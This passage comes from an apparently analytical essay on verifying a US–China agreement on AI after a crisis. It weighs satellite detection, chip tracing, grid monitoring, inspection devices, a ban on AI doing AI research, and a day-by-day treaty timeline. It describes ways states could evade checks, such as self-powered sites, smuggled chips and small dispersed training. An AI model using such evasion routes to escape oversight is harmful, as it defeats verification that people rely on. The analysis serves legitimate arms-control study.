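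The draft is about as ambitious as the comprehensive test ban that the West proposed in August 1962. In the weeks after a shock, a text as short and limited as the partial ban the West also proposed that month would be more useful.

### What a rival could see from outside

The size of a data centre largely determines whether another country can find it. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detection with Scher and colleagues' calculations of training time. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

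| H100-equivalents | Power use | What outsiders would notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very large site, hard to hide | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant on a small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hotel or hospital | 12 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing; fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days |
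| 16 | Under 0.02 megawatts | Nothing | 2 years |

The largest sites are the easiest to find, but they could also exceed the draft's limit in an afternoon, so someone would have to monitor them continuously. Satellites are good at finding sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that a government might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

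Chip sales reveal more, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors and only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of individual data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that between 100,000 and a million H100 chips had been smuggled into China.

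Electricity records could help narrow the gap. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how far a country's grid accounts can limit how much computing it could hide. The method does not cover sites that generate their own power, which gives a government an obvious way to hide a project.

Better algorithms would weaken all these methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, about 1,100 could train it in the same time two years from now, and about 120 in four years. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips, but 120 would fit in a shipping container. Developers may also learn to spread training over many small sites, so the draft would ban research on how to do this.

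Limits on training would do little about models that already exist. Anyone can keep a copy of a published model, and a thief can use a stolen one without training it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot recall published models and would restrict only how much further people could train them.

### How ready the inspection tools are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking how countries use thousands of AI chips. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start these soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide something. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think a cheating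 government could probably get around all three until engineers make substantial progress on them.

One difficulty is that both countries must trust the same equipment. An American inspector would not rely on a Chinese recorder, and China would not want an American one in its data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides could trust to record a data centre's traffic with the outside world. The design is still schematic and leaves open how to check that the recorded work complies with the rules.

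More money after a shock would help only up to a point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some of the research needs "substantial serial time", meaning that its steps must be done in sequence. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that chip features that could resist a capable government would take two to five years, while weaker versions would take months.

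Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a sign that severe threats can lead to "deep and relatively quick" cooperation between rivals. The agreements of 1963 support "relatively quick" but not "deep", because they avoided the kind of inspections that a verified limit on AI training would need.

### A ban on AI that improves itself

Some people want to ban AI systems from doing research that produces better AI systems, because such research could speed up progress beyond human control. To check such a ban, inspectors would have to know what researchers and their models were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, including search warrants, sting operations, auditors stationed in AI companies and software that reviews the companies' code.

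Small experiments are the main obstacle. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls that amount effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

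A ban could still work partly by deterring researchers with legal penalties. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and most would not risk prison. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but stresses that the figure is speculative. It also depends on people, rather than AI systems, doing the research. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human experts, though governments would face fewer legal objections to monitoring them.

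Negotiators would first have to define the ban. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code, and a rule against all such help would stop much of their ordinary work. A rule against fully automated research would be narrower, but a company could evade it by keeping one person nominally in charge. This measure has the least chance of quick agreement, even though it may address the greatest danger.

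### A shock on day 0

Suppose early in 2027 criminals use a stolen AI model to shut down ports and power stations in both China and the United States. Within two days, investigators in both countries agree on the cause. This is a favourable case for a quick agreement, because both governments are frightened and neither can easily blame the other.

By day 10, the presidents could have spoken and issued a joint statement. They could also have named officials to exchange warnings over existing lines, repeated the nuclear pledge and ordered their countries' companies to secure their models. They probably would not have signed anything new. The fastest of the earlier cases, the plan for Syria's chemical weapons, took 24 days and relied on an existing treaty.

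By day 60, the two governments could have signed a memorandum on AI incidents. Negotiators took about eleven weeks to agree on the hotline text in 1963, but this time both governments have already accepted the principle and could use existing equipment. Matched pauses of perhaps 90 days are also plausible by then, since Bush announced his cuts 37 days after the Moscow coup failed. But the model in this example was stolen, so the presidents might reasonably put better security ahead of a pause.

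By day 270, the two countries could sign a short treaty requiring each to register its largest data centres and give notice of its largest training runs. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took slightly longer and was signed 281 days after the Cuban crisis ended. The new treaty might also limit training if the limit were high enough to allow everything the two countries' companies were already doing. The US Senate would still have to approve it.

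The two countries could not have the full system that Scher and colleagues propose in place within weeks. Even if both signed that draft on day 270 and it took effect at once, their first registers of chips would not be due until day 390. An appendix allows two years to bring the smallest groups of chips under monitoring, until around day 1,000. Its timetable starts with every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, but only because it assumes that governments have already been tracking chips.

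Work done before day 0 could therefore change what is possible by day 270. Even before either government accepts a limit, officials could agree on which incidents need a warning, compare lists of large data centres and test inspection methods at a few willing companies.

### Does AI have an equivalent of the atmospheric test?

AI may have no activity like the atmospheric test, which was easy to see and which governments could give up without losing much. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off. No instrument can yet show from outside whether an AI system is dangerous. The largest data centres are easy to see, but they are also what governments and companies least want to give up.

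Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control and that countries should begin with confidence-building measures. That would leave incident warnings as the main candidate for a quick agreement.

Atmospheric tests were arguably easy to give up only because the nuclear powers could move their testing underground. An AI agreement could similarly let companies continue large training runs, but only at registered sites. An unregistered site would be a violation, whatever its owner used it for. Governments can often use satellite images to find a very large data centre and check whether it is registered, though the images cannot show what it is computing. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the largest sites, and compare this to the 1963 treaty, which started with the tests that were easiest to detect.

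Registration would reveal little, because intelligence agencies probably know where most of the largest sites are. It would make a large secret project riskier and give inspectors somewhere to start if the two governments later agreed on limits. But companies could keep training more powerful models at the registered sites.
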